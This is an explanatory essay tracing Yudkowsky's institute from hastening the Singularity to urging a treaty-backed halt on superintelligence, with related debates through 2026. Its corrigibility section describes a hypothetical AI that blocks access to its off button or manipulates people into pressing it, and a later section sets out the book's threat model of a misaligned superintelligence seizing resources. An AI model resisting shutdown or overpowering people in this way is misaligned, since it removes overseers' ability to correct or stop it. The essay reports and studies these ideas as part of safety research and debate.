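In Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the label can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI will largely decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very much alike to a medieval peasant. Knowing these shared assumptions helps an outsider understand the quarrel.

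Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that the real dispute is usually about facts. If you think AI might kill everyone within thirty years, you will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever your philosophy. This is mostly right, but philosophy matters more than Brennan allows when the risk is small, as the calculations in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* show.

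In 2023, before Brennan's essay appeared, Hughes and a co-author made a harsher criticism. They called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. This is consistent with Hughes's earlier accusation that Singularitarians had used Thiel's money to capture an organisation, since one donor can support several groups that disagree.

The first step of the thesis, about people and money, holds up well. *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes, 2002) announced that the association's board in January 2002 included Bostrom, Hughes, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky. More, Hal Finney and John Smart belonged to the wider group that made the association's decisions. Klein, Goertzel and Anissimov worked for both Singularitarian and immortalist organisations, and Thiel and Buterin paid for both. Even Torres had a place in this network,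 as Hughes in 2016 listed Torres among the rising writers the IEET had helped to promote.

That last example is also a reason to be careful, because Torres turned against most of what the network believed. The surveys are another, because about a third of the transhumanists who answered in 2013 were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, although they belonged to the audience most likely to hear about it. The label also covers people with different views. Brennan describes Singularitarianism as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, which fits both Kurzweil, who trusts the trend, and Yudkowsky, who came to fear it.

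People in the bundle can disagree even about what should be done about AI. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and criticises Yudkowsky for being willing to risk nuclear war to enforce a ban. Brennan replies that Torres's moratorium would also need some threat of force. Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on whether the research should stop.

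## Why did an institute founded to hasten the Singularity come to ask for a halt?

When Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he opposed banning technologies, even ones he considered deadly. In 2025, after the institute had tried several other plans, he and Nate Soares, its president, called for a treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They said that governments should be ready to bomb a data centre that broke it.

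### Teaching people to think

After Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how to build a safe AI, the institute needed people who could help with the problem and donors who could see why it mattered. According to the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* of the institute, now called MIRI, it spent about 2006 to 2012 mostly trying to build communities concerned with existential risk and with solving problems in general. The best known of these is the rationalist community, whose members try to apply probability theory and research on bias to their own beliefs and decisions.

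Yudkowsky wrote many of its central texts, the Sequences, as blog posts between 2006 and 2009, and started the website LessWrong in 2009. In 2010 he began a long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Its hero thinks that wizards should defeat death instead of accepting it, so even readers who didn't care about AI met an immortalist argument. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through the story.

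The institute was still small in 2011, when it worked out of four apartments in Berkeley. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors.

### Giving up the word "Singularity"

When the institute sold its annual summit to Singularity University, it agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. MIRI (2013) gave two further reasons in the announcement, *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and the institute wanted to do more technical research. When it introduced its new website a month later, MIRI said it had shifted its focus away from "movement-building".

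Some supporters were glad to lose the old name. A commenter on LessWrong's *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* wrote that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers weird first impressions. The organisation had done more than any other to associate the word with activism, and it handed the word to a business that taught people to profit from change.

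The institute said its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", a goal that a Singularitarian of 2000 could have endorsed. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) described the mission as addressing "the most serious hazards" of smarter-than-human AI, without mentioning any benefit.

### Research that its leaders gave up on

From 2013 the institute concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should behave. One problem, set out by Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues in *Corrigibility* (2015), was how to build an AI that lets people switch it off:

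- Suppose the AI values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down at someone's request at 2. It will try to keep people away from the off button.
- If it values shutting down at 20, it will try to get someone to press the button.
- If a correction makes both outcomes worth 10, it doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. But then it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in the next AI it builds.

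No solution in the paper avoided all of these failures. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 that an AI would accept correction if it was uncertain about its goals, and fourteen years later the institute was still trying to define what accepting correction would mean.

In 2017 the institute moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. In 2020, Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In late 2021, Yudkowsky called humanity's position "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

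One commenter on MIRI's update thought the institute was giving up too easily. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time, and then Einstein changed the field within a year.

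This is a good reason not to call the problem insoluble. But the institute's argument for a halt requires only that nobody will solve it in time. When the institute polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Anyone who expects it in fifty years has much less reason to give up on research.

### From research to public warning

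In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI had not expected politicians to listen, but later that year the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking each guest for the probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

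MIRI announced its new priorities in January 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that staff had become more pessimistic about making AI safe in time and relatively more hopeful about a long halt agreed between governments. In the strategy update, MIRI wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed less likely to work.

MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, written by its communications manager, went further. The institute wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning enough control over computing hardware to stop dangerous work if they later decided to. Other groups were already looking for compromises, and the institute thought it would be more useful to say exactly what it believed. It wanted to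 "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable, rather than move it.

Yudkowsky's original plan could work only if few people outside technology circles took the Singularity seriously, but the institute now wanted voters and politicians to take it very seriously.

Not all of the staff agreed. In a note to the strategy update, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was still the institute's greater strength, and that technical evidence would do more to convince regulators and company leaders than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter worried that if AI safety appeared to improve over the next few years, people who had heard the institute call the problem nearly hopeless might stop listening to its other warnings. Another replied that if the improvement was real, people should trust the institute less.

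### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book for general readers in September 2025. In outline, they argue that:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems rather than writing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses or can read the goals it ends up with.
2. Those goals will differ from what the trainers wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it fed their ancestors, and people responded by inventing sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
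3. A superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people and would want the resources they live on.
4. People couldn't stop it, and they wouldn't get a second attempt.

The first step shows how far the field has moved from the seed AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought programmers would write the AI's goals and explain their reasons to it, but today's methods give programmers no way to write goals into an AI.

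AI researchers mostly accept the first step, and much of the disagreement is about whether the third follows from the second. A system's goals can be imperfect and still leave room for people. Systems trained on human writing might pick up enough human concern to leave that room, and developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a weak system can't kill everyone, so its good behaviour doesn't show what a strong one would do.

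Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, distrusts this way of reasoning. In a 2026 essay that Haggstrom quotes, he wrote that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that Amodei should then say where this particular story goes wrong. Both points seem fair, and they leave a good deal of uncertainty. The case is then too weak to support the claim in the book's title, but it can still justify a halt, since someone who puts the risk at 10 percent may also want to wait.

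The treaty they propose would put the world's powerful AI chips in places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without such monitoring, and banning the publication of research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built an illegal data centre and ignored warnings, they say the others should be willing to destroy it, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

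The ban on research is needed because better methods would undermine the limit on chips. Suppose they cut the number of chips needed to train a system of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years and about five in nine, which is under the limit. A treaty that controlled only hardware would therefore delay such systems by only a few years. A longer halt would mean policing what researchers may discover and tell one another, which is much harder to verify than the contents of a building.

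### Which beliefs changed

| Question | Founding position, 2000–2001 | Position since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is superintelligence desirable? | Yes, as soon as possible | Yes, but only when people know how to make it safe |
| Would it be good to people? | Perhaps, if only because it is intelligent | No, if people build it with today's methods |
| Is delay possible? | No, it would fail or drive the work underground | Yes, though it is very difficult |
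| May people suppress a technology? | No, even one they consider deadly | Yes, by treaty and if necessary by force |
| Who should act? | A few programmers and their donors | Governments, with public support |

One of Yudkowsky's original objections to bans was that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to their enemies. The treaty would avoid this problem by binding every country, much like the controls on nuclear proliferation that he already supported. In 2000 he also thought a small private team might build the seed AI. The largest systems now need huge data centres full of chips that very few companies can make, and inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a small team.

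His doubts about people's judgement and the spread of regulation still apply. A ban on publishing better AI methods would cover much harmless research, and officials would have to decide what counts.

Yudkowsky still believes that a self-improving machine could leave humanity far behind, and that whoever builds one first decides the outcome for everyone. He also still expects a new technology, now AI instead of nanotechnology, to kill everyone soon unless people take drastic action. Sceptics can fairly point out that his nanotechnology forecast failed, but far more people share his worry this time. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it didn't commit them to his near-certainty about extinction or to a ban.

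### Do they still want a Singularity?

MIRI still wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. In its strategy update, it wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence". In its communications strategy, published a few months later, it wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and added, "We want humanity to build those systems".

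According to a note in the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares both think that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't try to solve the technical problem. They would rather see people enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading, and let the resulting smarter people work out how to build a safe AI. Enhancement is one of Vinge's four routes to the Singularity, and by his definition it would be a Singularity even before anyone built the AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky objected mainly that enhancement was too slow and expensive, and a long halt would remove the objection about speed.

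There is less evidence on longer lives. The strategy update promises "unprecedented levels of prosperity" if humanity comes through safely, but neither it nor the communications strategy mentions ageing. In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wrote that if he could write the laws freely, he might make one exception to the halt, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop it at once if it complicated matters. He would apparently like medicine to keep advancing during a halt, but he puts survival first, as Anissimov had advised immortalists to do.

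A halt lasting decades would still mean that many people now alive die before a superintelligence can help them. In 2000 Yudkowsky gave his grandparents' survival as a reason to hurry. He still wants to save people, but he now supports a halt because he thinks hurrying would kill everyone, including future generations.

### Others who kept parts of the programme

Like the institute in its early years, followers of *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, want to hasten AI. The movement began in 2022 in an online newsletter by four people using pseudonyms. *Forbes* revealed the following year that one of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Followers want AI development to go ahead without restrictions, and generally consider the risk of extinction negligible. Many of them expect competition between many AIs to keep each one in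 check, as some of Yudkowsky's early opponents did.

Verdon and his allies also argue that life exists because it helps the universe increase its entropy, and that civilisation should therefore grow and use more energy. Even if this were good physics, it wouldn't show what people should want, since an asteroid strike also increases entropy. The argument doesn't depend on human survival, and the journalist Ellen Huet was disturbed by the idea that natural selection might let AI replace people. Yudkowsky found a similar appeal in his "Shiva-Singularity" in 2000.

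Max More reached a milder version of the same conclusion. In 2004 he proposed the "proactionary principle", under which people who want to restrict a technology must count the harm the restriction would do as well as the harm it would prevent. He applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*, arguing that the case for doom rests on too many unproven assumptions and that during a pause people would die of disease and ageing whom AI might have helped to save. His principle works well for dangers that people can notice and correct as they go, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI is one of them. Yudkowsky would say that nobody can correct a mistake after a superintelligence has killed them.

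The British futurist David Wood, who wrote *The Abolition of Aging* (2016), still calls himself a singularitarian on his business card. He explains the label in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. He thinks artificial general intelligence is possible, might arrive within a few decades, and would be very hard to control. It might cure ageing or be catastrophic. He doesn't give a date, because one breakthrough could speed up the work as suddenly as the Wright brothers' demonstrations sped up aviation.

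Wood rejects the young Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence would also be super-ethical. He points out that clever people are often wicked, and that a machine's idea of perfect ethics might leave as little room for humans as builders leave for ants. Even if a perfectly built machine would be good, the real one might contain mistakes, or its makers might have blocked it from refusing orders. Someone could hold all the beliefs that make up Wood's stance and do nothing, but he wants people to act before such a machine exists, which brings him close to the activist sense of Singularitarianism.

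### Longer lives as a company promise

The heads of AI companies now make promises that immortalists used to make. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He called this "on trend" because life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century and AI might fit a century of progress in biology into a decade. After that, people might reach escape velocity and live as long as they wanted. But much of the twentieth century's gain came from fewer children dying, so a second doubling would need a different kind of progress.

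Amodei gives personal reasons for hoping that AI will cure disease in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said something similar in 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy life.

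These people can do much more to realize their hopes than Ettinger or Harrington could. They also have products to sell, so their forecasts need independent support, which medicine hasn't yet provided.

### Did Yudkowsky help to create the companies?

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, describes Yudkowsky's influence in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. According to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Peter Thiel warns Altman in the opening scene that people who fear AI have become part of OpenAI's own culture, and Altman seems impatient with him. The summary presents Yudkowsky's ideas as important background to how OpenAI was set up.

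Thiel isn't a neutral witness, and given how he talks about Altman and Yudkowsky, he may well exaggerate Yudkowsky's power over other people. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of the book, calls him a mentor to both men and quotes him describing the pessimists as "black-pilled and Luddite". By September 2025 he had gone much further. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes him telling an audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He also told Hagey, according to Kirkus Reviews, that "we should treat" Altman "as more of a messiah figure".

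In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky was by then trying to stop the work. But at least the claim about DeepMind has other evidence behind it, because its founders met Thiel through the institute's 2010 summit.

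There is less reason to believe that Yudkowsky's ideas controlled OpenAI's staff. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Many stood to lose a lot of money, so the letter doesn't show what they thought about extinction, only that the employees who feared AI were either few or unwilling to side with the board.

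Yudkowsky and Altman both want very long lives, but they disagree about whether building AI now is a way to get them. The review makes the two men sound more different than they are by contrasting Yudkowsky, who expects doom, with Altman, who invests in ways to "cheat death".

### Slow down or stop?

In September 2026, Amodei said that AI companies were improving their systems too fast for safety work to keep up. He proposed that they admit permanent outside evaluators, coordinate on limits, and seek agreements with other countries, including China. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies supported a slowdown. But Amodei wasn't asking for a halt, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* makes clear.

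He published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, whereas the Singularitarians of 2000 had wanted no such limit.

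Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new leading model, Anthropic wouldn't use it for research on making later models more capable. Haggstrom (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. The driver needed to stop, and Amodei was offering to slow to 50. Haggstrom now thought the offer was closer to slowing to 85. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to a dangerous one, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

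The rationalist writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead by example, so that other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that a company can only lead this way by also racing towards superintelligence, and that its rivals copy the racing too. He doesn't think Anthropic's practices are good enough to justify that.

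In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. His first reason is close to the case Yudkowsky made against bans in 2000, and his second includes the hope of curing disease.

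Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want America to resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. He therefore accepts Yudkowsky's old point that it is dangerous for one side to hold back alone.
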